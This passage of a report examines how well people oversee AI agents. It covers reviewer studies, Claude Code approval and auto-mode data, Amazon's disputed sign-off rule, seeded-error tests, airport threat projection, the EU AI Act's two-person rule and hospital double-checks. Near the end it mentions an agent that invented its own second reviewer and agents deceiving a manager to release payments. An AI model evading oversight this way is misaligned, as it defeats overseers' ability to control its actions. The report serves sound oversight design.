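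| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Confidence after accepting a right answer | 5.0 | 4.7 |

With the new display, people found errors about 40 seconds faster and were more confident in their verdicts, but they caught the same number of errors as before. Their accuracy rose slightly only because they raised two fewer false alarms.

The change in confidence could make reviewers' mistakes harder to catch. With the standard display, people were noticeably less sure about the wrong answers they accepted than about the right ones, so a manager could have asked reviewers how sure they were and rechecked the doubtful approvals. This method would no longer work with the new display, because people were equally confident in their wrong and right approvals.

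The numbers are small, with only 11 missed errors for each display. When people caught an error, they saved an estimated 0.65 standard deviations of time, a medium-sized effect, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a saving of 1.54 to a loss of 0.12. The estimated increase in confidence when they missed an error is 0.85, with an interval from 0.01 to 1.88. The results are also compatible with a sizeable effect on accuracy in either direction.

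The ticks may explain some of the added confidence. The researchers based them on the agent's account, so when the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the display showed a green tick. An automatic version would probably do the same. In the roof claim, such a display would put a tick beside "damage occurred during the policy period", because the record gives the date as 3 June. A reviewer would have to open the original form to see that it gives the date as 28 May.

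People may also catch fewer than 13 of 24 in ordinary work. Many participants redid the task themselves in the browser, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest may have hidden a difference between the displays. Several participants wanted a less demanding way to check because they would not make that much effort in everyday life.

The list of assumptions still looks worth keeping. In the first study, only two people noticed the agent's assumption that the family did not live in Washington State, which affects the price of an aquarium ticket. Participants in the second study praised the list, and some used it to find errors.

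### How often people approve, refuse and interrupt

Most of the published data on approval steps comes from coding agents. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its requests to run a command or take a similar action, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They reject 39% of its plans.

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate for commands as a sign that many people approve them without reading. But most commands are harmless, so a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. The figure for plans is also ambiguous, since a user may reject a sound plan because they changed their mind.

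Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study. They knew it was a study but not which behaviour it measured. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of an ordinary approval request, though approving it was harmless. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

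Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, barely more than auto mode alone. The testers caught a smaller share of those 116 commands (5%) than of the full set, so the commands auto mode missed were probably harder for people to catch too.

Anthropic used these results to justify a product decision. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and people who could lose their own files might read requests more carefully. The decline over a session could be partly because people who approve requests quickly are more likely to reach 50 of them. Even so, 13.6% is so low that these effects would have to be large for the approval step to look reliable. Willison points out that the automated check would still have let 11% of the dangerous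 commands through.

Many experienced users stop approving individual actions altogether. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

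Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, in which people stop approving each action and intervene when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the interruption rate doesn't show how much harm people prevented. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Claude itself classified the reasons, and the data covers one company's product between late 2025 and early 2026.

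An interruption also comes after the agent has started to act. That works well when a programmer can undo a bad edit, but it would be a poor substitute for approval when the agent is about to send money.

### Amazon's disputed approval rule

In early March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in a week, including one that kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices for about six hours. The Financial Times reported that an internal briefing linked a "trend of incidents" to AI-assisted changes, among other causes, and that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer to sign off on such changes (Rogelberg, 2026, *'Proceed with caution'*).

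Amazon denied the report of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon concluded that the cause was "unrelated to AI" and that its systems had let a user error spread further than it should have.

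The internal documents, as reporters described them, fit less well with that conclusion. The Financial Times saw two versions of a document prepared for a meeting about the outages. The first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in incidents since the third quarter of the previous year, but somebody removed the reference before the meeting, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. Amazon may have been hiding an embarrassing finding, or someone may have been correcting a mistake. Roytburg also cites a CNBC report on a note in which Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the store.

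Amazon's denial and the news reports about approvals may conflict less than they first appear to. Amazon's spokesperson specifically denied that junior engineers need senior sign-off on every AI-assisted change. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes temporary rules for about 335 critical systems, which reportedly require extra approvals and documentation. NDTV reports that changes need two reviews before going live. If these rules cover every engineer who changes a critical system, Amazon could add approval steps and still accurately deny having a special rule for AI-assisted work.

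Later accounts do not make this distinction. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reports the sign-off rule as fact, and Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* uses it as an example of good practice. A better-documented example is the mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which Amazon confirmed it had introduced after an earlier incident in its cloud business.

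Nobody has published figures on how many faulty changes any of these reviews stopped. It is also unclear whether a senior engineer would have caught the bad advice. An engineer who remembered that the wiki was out of date might have, but one who checked the change against the same wiki would have found that it matched.

Amazon's remark about errors spreading too far is useful whichever account is right. Limiting how much of the website one change can affect reduces the damage even when the engineer, the AI tool and the reviewer are all wrong.

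### How many reviewers would it take?

Suppose a company runs 50 agents and each makes 20 requests an hour. If 10% of the 1,000 requests go to people and each takes two minutes to review, the company needs 200 minutes of reviewing every hour, or 3.3 full-time reviewers who never take a break. If each reviewer can concentrate for 45 minutes of every hour, the company needs 4.4 reviewers.

Three reviewers working without pause can handle 90 of the 100 requests that arrive each hour, so 80 are waiting after an eight-hour day. The agents can't proceed with the tasks awaiting review, and the reviewers can clear the queue only by spending less time on each request.

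| Time per request | Full-time reviewers needed for 100 requests an hour |
|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 0.4 |
| 30 seconds | 0.8 |
| 1 minute | 1.7 |
| 2 minutes | 3.3 |
| 4 minutes | 6.7 |
| 10 minutes | 16.7 |

Participants in the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues took roughly four minutes per answer and still missed nearly half of the wrong answers. At 15 seconds per item, one person could handle the whole queue with time to spare. That person could read the agent's summary but would rarely have time to open the original document, so under time pressure reviewers probably drop the independent part of a check first.

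Cutting the time spent on each request makes an approval step look much cheaper, but the company's records would still show a named person's approval for every request. To detect rushed reviews, the company would need to track how long each one took and, preferably, whether the reviewer opened anything besides the summary.

Adding agents has the same effect. If the company doubles the number of agents to 100 and keeps three reviewers, the time available for each request falls from 108 seconds to 54.

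### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that hiring enough reviewers would not solve the problem, because the way companies now build and use agents wears down the abilities that oversight depends on. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer." They build on a 1983 paper in which Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation: the more work a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when the machine fails.

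Their argument combines several problems that develop at different speeds. Automation bias can affect someone on the first request of the day, as when the participant in the pizza task believed the agent's log without counting the items in the cart. Approval fatigue builds up over a session. Loss of skill takes longer and happens when people stop doing the underlying work themselves, so an assessor who has spent two years approving agents' decisions may no longer be good at assessing a roof.

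Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that could arise without any developer intending it. Developers use people's approvals to train and evaluate agents. If tired reviewers approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training will favour agents that produce confident, simplified summaries, which are even easier to approve without thought.

Anthropic's testers became less likely to refuse a dangerous command as the session went on, which is consistent with fatigue. The evidence for lasting loss of skill comes mostly from other uses of AI, such as essay writing, and from people's own reports. Mitchell and colleagues have not tested whether agent reviewers get worse over months, and the feedback loop is a hypothesis.

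They propose remedies for both the developers of agents and the organisations that use them:

- Reviewers record their own judgement before they see the agent's recommendation.
- The system asks a question at important moments, such as what evidence would change the reviewer's mind.
- Agents finish a logical unit of work and present it as a whole, so that people can judge related actions together.
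- Organisations schedule breaks, rotate reviewers between tasks, and have them regularly do the underlying work without AI.
- The reviewer is someone who doesn't benefit from approving the work, and whose employer doesn't set targets for speed.
- Organisations watch for warning signs, such as reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same.

Recording a judgement first would be especially useful for the roof claim. If the claims manager had to read the original form and write down the date of damage before seeing the agents' record, the manager would write 28 May and the discrepancy would be obvious. But this review would take longer than two minutes, so the company would have to send fewer claims to the manager or hire more people.

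Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that early evidence suggests users dislike systems designed to stop them relying too much on AI. They also note that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may learn to satisfy the measure without reviewing more carefully, for example by waiting a minute before clicking if the company flags shorter reviews.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the person to authorise actions partway through a longer plan. They also respond to the objection that better explanations and logs will be enough. They agree that these are necessary but doubt that they are sufficient, because people seldom read explanations closely and can trust them too much. The third study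 by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues supports this doubt, since a display that participants liked made them more confident in their mistaken judgments.

### Reserving people for risky actions

Reid and colleagues suggest that an organisation can protect its reviewers' attention by letting automatic checks handle routine requests and reserving people for irreversible, unusual or high-impact actions. Anthropic now recommends a similar arrangement for Claude Code, in which auto mode handles most approval decisions and people still review important changes to live systems.

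Reviewing only irreversible actions could save reviewers a lot of time. Anthropic's February analysis classified only 0.8% of agents' actions as apparently irreversible. At that rate, eight of the 1,000 requests an hour in the example above would need review. Two reviewers could divide these between them and spend 15 minutes on each, long enough to look at the original evidence. However, Claude did the classifying, and nearly half of the actions in the analysis were in software engineering. The share would be much higher for an insurer whose agents pay claims.

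Choosing cases by risk also makes faults more common in the review queue. Suppose five of the 1,000 requests are bad. A random sample of 100 would contain half a bad request on average, or one in 200. If a rule selects 100 requests that include four of the five, one in 25 is bad. People are better at finding things that turn up more often. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019) reviews experiments in which people missed more targets when these appeared in about 2% of images than in 50%. When targets were rare, people examined fewer objects and decided sooner that nothing was there.

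How well this works depends on the rule that decides what counts as risky. The roof claim looked like an ordinary storm claim for an amount under the limit, so a rule based on size or novelty would have let it through. In the scheduling attack described earlier, each question about the professor's calendar was harmless on its own, but the combination was revealing. A rule that scores one request at a time would probably miss that attack too.

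The company can test its rule by also sending reviewers a small random sample of the requests the rule classifies as low-risk. Reviewing ten an hour at two minutes each would take 20 minutes of reviewers' time every hour. Any serious fault in the sample would suggest that the rule is too loose.

Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, would widen an agent's authority only where there is evidence that people or tools can detect its failures, recover from them safely and exercise appropriate control. A button for taking over from the agent doesn't count as such evidence. They describe the condition as a rule of thumb from a literature review, and they haven't tested whether organisations that follow it have fewer accidents.

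Mitchell and colleagues accept a good deal of this. Their remedies include automatic checks and limits on what agents may do without approval. The remaining disagreement is about keeping reviewers in practice. A reviewer who sees only eight difficult cases an hour will be less tired but may gradually forget what an ordinary case looks like, and recognising an odd case takes experience with ordinary ones. The claims manager could keep in practice by assessing a few routine claims each week from the original forms, without the agents' record. Comparing these assessments with the agents' decisions would also provide an independent check.

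### Planting errors to see who notices

In a seeded-error test, a company plants faults among the requests to find out how well its reviewers are doing without waiting for an accident. Mitchell and colleagues call these faults canaries and suggest giving reviewers who miss one a break, different work or more training.

In the example company, planting two faults an hour among the 100 requests would take about four minutes of reviewing time. Over a 40-hour week, that makes 80 planted faults, or about 24 for each full-time reviewer, which is enough for only a rough score. If a reviewer catches 18 of 20, the observed rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. The company could learn a lot about the team in a week but would need longer to compare individuals.

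The company should also count false alarms, as with auditing agents. It has to make sure that a planted fault never takes effect, even if a reviewer approves it. Anthropic did this by changing only the text that testers saw. In a claims system, a separate control would have to cancel any planted payment after the reviewer's decision.

Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted faults. If one engineer writes all the false claims, the claims may share a style or use unfamiliar customer names. Reviewers could then score well by spotting these signs while missing real errors. It would help to build the faults from past incidents, change them often, and compare the share that reviewers catch with the errors that customers or auditors find later.

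### Planted threats at airports

Airport security has long tested working staff with planted faults. Software called threat image projection inserts pictures of guns, knives or bombs into X-ray images of real passengers' bags. The screener is supposed to flag the threat and then learns it was a test. This keeps staff alert, scores their performance, and gives them feedback that real threats are too rare to provide.

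In the United States, airport security directors must monitor the scores monthly, and screeners who fall below a target must take remedial training, according to *Aviation Security*, a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. At many airports, European Union rules require screeners who miss the minimum to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

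Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, tested whether screeners can tell when threats in X-ray images are fake. They asked 51 professional screeners at a European airport to rate 600 images with fake threats added. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, they found that 34% looked unrealistic. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object or lie at an odd angle. In others, it was somewhere no attacker would put it, such as a gun on top of a small purse.

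Most of the images that screeners rated as unrealistic showed loose items in a tray. They rated 65% of these loose-item images as unrealistic, compared with 8% of the images in which the threat was inside a bag. Better placement could therefore fix much of the problem.

Screeners at the airport detected 88% of the planted threats on average. Riz à Porta and colleagues think this probably overstates the share of real threats the screeners would find, because the unrealistic images should be easier to spot. But they cite evidence that screeners who do better on planted images also do better on a separate certification test. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing people than for estimating how many threats get through. The same is probably true of planted errors in agents' work.

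The 88% is also far above the 13.6% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers caught. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but screeners are trained specialists who only look for threats while screening. They also know that tests will keep coming and that they will hear the result. Someone who approves an agent's commands while trying to finish a piece of software has none of these advantages.

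A seeded-error programme can fail because nobody looks at the results. GAO found in 2016 that some American airports had not reported their scores as required between 2009 and 2014, and that officials did not systematically analyse test results for national trends. GAO said the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the screening, later fixed the reporting problem.

The TSA also uses covert tests, in which people carry prohibited items through a checkpoint. These test the whole process, including searches and how screeners deal with passengers, whereas projected images test only whether someone notices a picture. But after an independent contractor ran its own tests, the TSA found that the pass rates from one covert programme were unreliable. The airports' own testers used local role players, who may have been easier for staff to recognise or may have run the tests differently,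 though GAO's published summary doesn't establish the cause. GAO also reports that in 2017, covert tests by the inspector general of the TSA's parent department again found weaknesses in screeners' performance.

The insurer's equivalent of a covert test would be to have an outsider submit a false claim and follow it through all four agents and the claims manager. Planted errors in the manager's queue would show whether the manager notices a bad request, but the false claim would also show whether such a request reaches the manager.

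## Checks by two people: the European rule and the hospital evidence

If planted errors show that a single reviewer misses too much, an obvious response is to add a second. European law will soon require a second reviewer for one kind of AI. Hospitals have relied on the same safeguard for decades, and researchers have observed nurses to find out how well it works.

### What Article 14 requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, sets extra requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, including human oversight. *Article 14* (European Commission) requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. A supplier can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the organisation that uses it, or do both. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

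The article lists what overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The examples on the right apply the list to the insurer's claims agents, whether or not the law would class them as high-risk.

| What overseers must be able to do | Example from the claims chain |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, monitor it, and notice anomalies | Know that the intake agent sometimes confuses dates |
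| Stay aware of automation bias | Remember that a tidy claim record can be wrong |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know that "approved" means the claim fits the record, which may not match the form |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Refuse the roof claim, or assess it by hand |
| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Halt all four agents without leaving payments half finished |

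This list is sensible, but it sets no standard for how well people must use these abilities. The article does not specify what share of faults overseers must catch, or explicitly give them evidence from outside the system. A claims manager could have all five abilities and still approve the roof claim because the record gives the date as 3 June.

For a group of agents, a "stop" button would also need to halt any sub-agents they had launched.

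### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as a stadium camera system that compares faces in the crowd with photographs of banned fans. The stadium may not act on a match until at least two people have separately verified and confirmed it. Each must have the necessary competence, training and authority. These conditions resemble the competence and influence that US bank regulators expect of a challenger, but the article omits the regulators' other condition, incentives.

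Suppose the cameras produce 1,000 matches, of which 100 are wrong, and a guard working alone would confirm 20 of the wrong ones. If an equally accurate second guard judges the faces separately and makes unrelated mistakes, both will confirm about four. If the second guard just agrees with the first, the stadium will still stop 20 innocent people.

Requiring two confirmations also causes more correct matches to be rejected. If each guard mistakenly rejects 10% of the 900 correct matches, one guard loses 90 of them and two guards working separately lose 171. The article doesn't cover what happens when the guards disagree. A manager could perhaps keep asking until a second person says yes, which would defeat the purpose of the second check.

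The Act's recitals, which explain its aims, make the rule look less demanding. *Recital 73*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows the two people to work for the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. It also states that the rule should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and that it could be enough for the system to log the two people's separate verifications automatically.

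"Separately" suggests that each person should do their own check. But neither the article nor the recital explicitly bars the second person from seeing the first one's answer. A log would show two confirmations whether the second guard studied the face or just clicked.

The two-person requirement also has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. It applies only where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate. The exception could remove the second check in situations where a wrong match might lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

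### When the rules start to apply

None of this applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, set these dates:

| System | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses that the Act lists in Annex III, including remote biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products already subject to the EU safety laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

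The legislators noted that technical standards were late and that national authorities had been slow to set up the bodies and procedures for assessing compliance.

If a system is on the market or in use before the relevant date, the requirements apply only if its design later changes significantly. A private stadium that installed face recognition in November 2027 could therefore keep using it without the two-person check until such a change. Suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

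### Repeating a calculation or confirming an answer

Nurses in many hospitals must have a colleague check certain medicines before giving them to a patient. In an independent double-check, the second nurse works from the original order without knowing the first nurse's result. In a primed double-check, the first nurse tells the second what to expect.

Suppose a doctor orders 15 milligrams of a drug per kilogram of body weight for a child who weighs 12 kilograms. The right dose is 180 milligrams, or 3.6 millilitres of a syrup that contains 50 milligrams per millilitre. The first nurse misreads the weight as 21 kilograms, calculates 315 milligrams and draws up 6.3 millilitres. If this nurse shows a colleague the syringe and asks them to confirm "315 milligrams, 6.3 millilitres", the colleague can divide 315 by 50, look at the syringe and correctly find that the volume matches the stated dose.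 A colleague who started from the chart would get 3.6 millilitres and see that something was wrong.

The primed check is weaker partly because the colleague never looks at the weight. The colleague also starts with a plausible answer and tends to look for signs that it is right, which psychologists call confirmation bias.

The other problem is that each nurse may rely on the other. The first may prepare the dose less carefully because somebody will check it, and the second may look less carefully because somebody competent prepared it. A junior nurse may also hesitate to contradict a senior one.

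If two checkers each relax, the benefit of the second check can disappear, as it can when a person relies on an AI checker. Suppose one nurse working alone would miss 10% of errors, but each nurse in a pair relaxes and misses 20%. If their errors had a correlation of 0.39, a figure borrowed from Kohli's AI judges for illustration, about 10% of errors would get past both, as many as one nurse would miss alone.

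### What observers saw in a children's hospital

In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), Westbrook and colleagues had trained observers follow 298 nurses on nine wards of a children's hospital in Sydney. The observers, who didn't see the medication charts, recorded 5,140 doses given to 1,523 children. A reviewer who didn't know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared the observations with the charts to find errors.

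The hospital's policy called for independent checks and gave detailed instructions for doing them, with a flow chart. Of the 3,563 doses that required a double-check, nurses did a primed check on 3,296 (92.5%) and an independent check on only 36 (1.0%). The other 231 had an incomplete check or none. A manager who counted completed double-checks would have seen high compliance, although nurses almost never did the independent checks the policy called for.

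| | Double-check required | Double-check optional |
|---|---|---|
| Doses observed | 3,563 | 1,577 |
| Doses that two nurses checked | 3,332 | 416 |
| Of these, independent checks | 36 | 7 |
| Errors per 100 doses after a double-check | 72 | 29 |
| Errors per 100 doses without one | 71 | 37 |
| Odds of any error with a double-check, compared with 1.0 without (95% interval) | 0.89 (0.65–1.21) | 0.71 (0.54–0.95) |

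The error rates are high partly because the researchers counted any departure from the doctor's order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, and one dose could have several errors. They rated most of the affected doses as having minor potential for harm at worst.

Where double-checks were compulsory, they made no clear difference to the number of errors or their potential harm. This does not prove they were useless, because only 231 doses lacked a full double-check, and the interval is wide enough to include a reduction of about a third in the odds of an error. The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to test whether those work.

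More surprisingly, errors were less common when nurses asked for an optional second check, and dose errors in particular fell from 29 to 17 per 100 doses. Yet all but seven of these 416 checks were primed too, so independence can't explain the difference. Nurses with less than two years' experience asked for optional checks more often, and Westbrook and colleagues suggest that nurses use their judgement about when a second look is worthwhile. A colleague asked about a real doubt may pay more attention than one doing a routine check. The nurses who asked may also have been more careful in ways that the researchers' adjustments didn't capture.

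The second nurse spent an average of 6.4 minutes on each check. Across the hospital, that came to about 133 hours of nursing time a day and cost roughly 2.7 million Australian dollars a year. The estimate leaves out the time nurses spent looking for a colleague.

Other studies also found that people skip much of the check. In a British children's hospital where observers watched 2,000 doses, nurses double-checked most steps at least 90% of the time but the dose calculation only 30% of the time. *Opioid Room of Horrors* reports that staff in a simulation with planted hazards completed a median of one of the seven items in a double-check.

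Training alone may not solve this. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies and found that nurses skipped or weakened checks because of interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medicine rooms or because no colleague was available. Some thought the check was unnecessary. Reminders, feedback and barcode systems improved compliance in the four studies that tested such measures, but Zhao and colleagues describe these evaluations as limited and inconsistent.

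### What the wider research found about errors and harm

Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, searched for every relevant hospital study up to October 2018 and found 13. They rated only three as good, and one of those measured only compliance. None of the 13 measured harm to patients. They concluded that there was not enough evidence to show that double-checks reduce errors or harm.

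One of the other two good studies observed 1,058 doses in a Finnish hospital. The odds of an error were 56% lower for double-checked doses. It is unclear how independent these checks were. Westbrook and colleagues report that the study didn't define double-checking, but others describe its checks as independent.

The other was a trial by Douglass and colleagues, described in PSNet's *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (2018). The researchers randomly assigned 43 pairs of nurses to single or double checks and planted two errors in a simulated case. Of the pairs assigned to double checks, 33% found the wrong dose, compared with 9% of those assigned to single checks. All of the double-checking pairs noticed the wrong drug, compared with 54% of the others.

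The differences are large, perhaps suspiciously so. If one check finds 9% of wrong doses, two independent checks should find about 17%, and the equivalent figure for the wrong drug is 79%. The double-checking group found more than this, which could be chance in such a small trial. It could also be because that group handled insulin while the single-checking group handled a sedative, and nurses may be more careful with insulin whether or not a second check is required. Even with double-checks, two thirds of the pairs missed the wrong dose. In some cases the first nurse was rightly worried, but the second nurse reassured them.

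Larger studies have more serious faults. In one trial of 5,238 insulin injections, the researchers relied on nurses' reports of their own errors in the double-checking group but searched patients' records for errors in the other group. This difference would make double-checking look better than it was. The apparent benefit was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for the same nurse giving many injections.

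An older trial on three geriatric wards found 2.1 errors per 1,000 doses with double-checks and 3.0 with single checks. Single-checking would save an estimated 17 hours of nursing time per 1,000 doses, so double-checks took about 20 extra hours for each recorded error they prevented. The true figure may have been lower, because the researchers relied partly on voluntary reports and probably missed many errors.

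Some evidence about harm comes from outside the review. *Associations of person-related, environment-related and communication-related factors on medication errors* examined errors that hospitals had already recorded. Errors that occurred despite a double-check were less likely to have caused possible or probable harm. This could mean double-checks stop the worst errors. But the audit left out every dose that went well, so it can't show how many errors the checks prevented.

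### The defenders' reply

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American non-profit, argues that weak studies of badly performed checks are not a fair test of double checking. Its 2019 reply to Koyama and colleagues, *Published Review of Independent Double Checks*, points out that few of the 13 studies separated independent checks from primed ones. More than half looked at checks on all types of medicine, whereas ISMP recommends that hospitals reserve independent checks for a few especially dangerous drugs and tasks, so that nurses have time to do them properly.

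ISMP is right that the research has barely tested independent checking. The Sydney results, published a year after its reply, support this because so few of the checks there were independent.

Its claim that all seven studies of effectiveness found fewer errors with double-checks is less convincing. One study counted four errors in seven months with double-checks and five in seven months without. In another, a larger share of errors reached the patient after a double-check (nine of ten) than after a single check (16 of 23).

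ISMP counts the simulation trial as a success, whereas Koyama and colleagues classify it in their review as showing no association. The trial had so few pairs of nurses that the result for the wrong-dose error was compatible with anything from a slight disadvantage to a very large benefit.

There is little direct evidence for the advice to use few checks, though it is plausible. In a survey of 89 Italian neonatal units, *Medical error in neonatal units* found that about 70% of units that double-checked only high-risk drugs during preparation reported at least five errors a year. The figure was 27% for units that double-checked every drug and 38% for those that double-checked none. Selective checking can hardly be worse than no checking, so the pattern probably reflects other differences between the units or differences in how well they record errors.

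Even if a fair test showed that independent checks work very well, hospitals might still have trouble getting nurses to do them. In Sydney, nurses did independent checks 1% of the time under a detailed policy. An organisation deciding whether to adopt a two-person rule needs to know what people will do under the rule, as well as what an ideal check could achieve.

In Britain, by contrast, Fylan, Lawton and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Administration of Medicines Intervention (SAM-I)*, plan to replace routine double-checks with careful single checks in six services across three National Health Service trusts. Nurses could still ask a colleague about one difficult element, such as a complex calculation, much like the optional checks that seemed to help in Sydney. The study is meant to test whether the change is practical before a randomised trial, so it won't show whether single checks are as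 safe as double-checks.

Fylan and colleagues also cite a 2023 review by McMullan and colleagues that covered other high-risk industries, including aviation and chemical processing. The review found no improvement in error detection when two people checked a task instead of one, so the disappointing results don't seem to be limited to nursing.

### What carries over to people overseeing agents

A person who approves an agent's work is usually doing a primed check. The agent presents an answer, often with a confident explanation, and the person decides whether it looks right. If the insurer adds a second claims manager who sees the same record, both managers start from the recorded date of 3 June, and the insurer gets two approvals without anyone checking the date.

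Experiments with people overseeing AI give some idea of how much a second reviewer might add. Participants in the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues caught 13 of 24 wrong answers. If two such people judged every answer separately and made unrelated mistakes, together they would catch about 79% of the wrong answers. In Anthropic's test, 13.6% of testers refused a dangerous command, so on the same assumption two testers would stop about 25% of such commands, or fewer if they tended to miss the same ones. The people in both studies worked alone, so these figures don't show how pairs would behave. They suggest, though, that adding a second inattentive reviewer is a poor substitute for making the first one's task easier to do well.

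The low rate of independent checks in Sydney may not recur at the insurer, because software can enforce independence, which a ward policy cannot. The insurer could send a claim to two managers in different offices and hide the agents' record and the other manager's answer from each of them until both had entered the date from the original form. Neither manager would have to find a free colleague or contradict a senior one in person.

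Software can also discourage checking if it adds work. In Sydney, the odds of completing a required double-check were 28% lower on wards with electronic medication records than on those with paper charts. Westbrook and colleagues suggest this may be because both nurses had to log on to a computer.

Agents can make too many requests for people to check each one for as long as nurses check each dose. The example company's 50 agents make 1,000 requests an hour, and second checks on all of them would take about 107 hours at 6.4 minutes each. The insurer would have to reserve double-checks for a few consequential actions, much as ISMP recommends for dangerous drugs, and hold those actions until both people had answered. Such holds have a drawback already known in hospitals, where waiting for a second nurse can delay urgent medicines.

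Agents' mistakes also repeat, unlike most slips by nurses. A nurse who misreads a weight affects one dose, but an intake agent that mistakes inspection dates for dates of damage may do so in every claim with an inspection report. If 5% of claims contain that fault, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Two people who carefully checked 60 claims might find a fault that affects thousands, and the insurer could then correct all of those claims. Sampling would do little to catch a single large payment to the wrong person.

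Hospitals also require two people for some drugs partly to prevent theft. A second person can be useful for this even if they catch few honest mistakes, because a dishonest employee would need an accomplice. Similarly, an agent that tries to release a payment by deceiving one manager would also have to deceive a second. But studies of medication errors provide little evidence about deception, and in the myNetwork incident the agent invented its own second reviewer. A two-person rule for agents' actions therefore needs a way to verify that both approvals come from real, authorised people, using accounts that the agents can't create or control.
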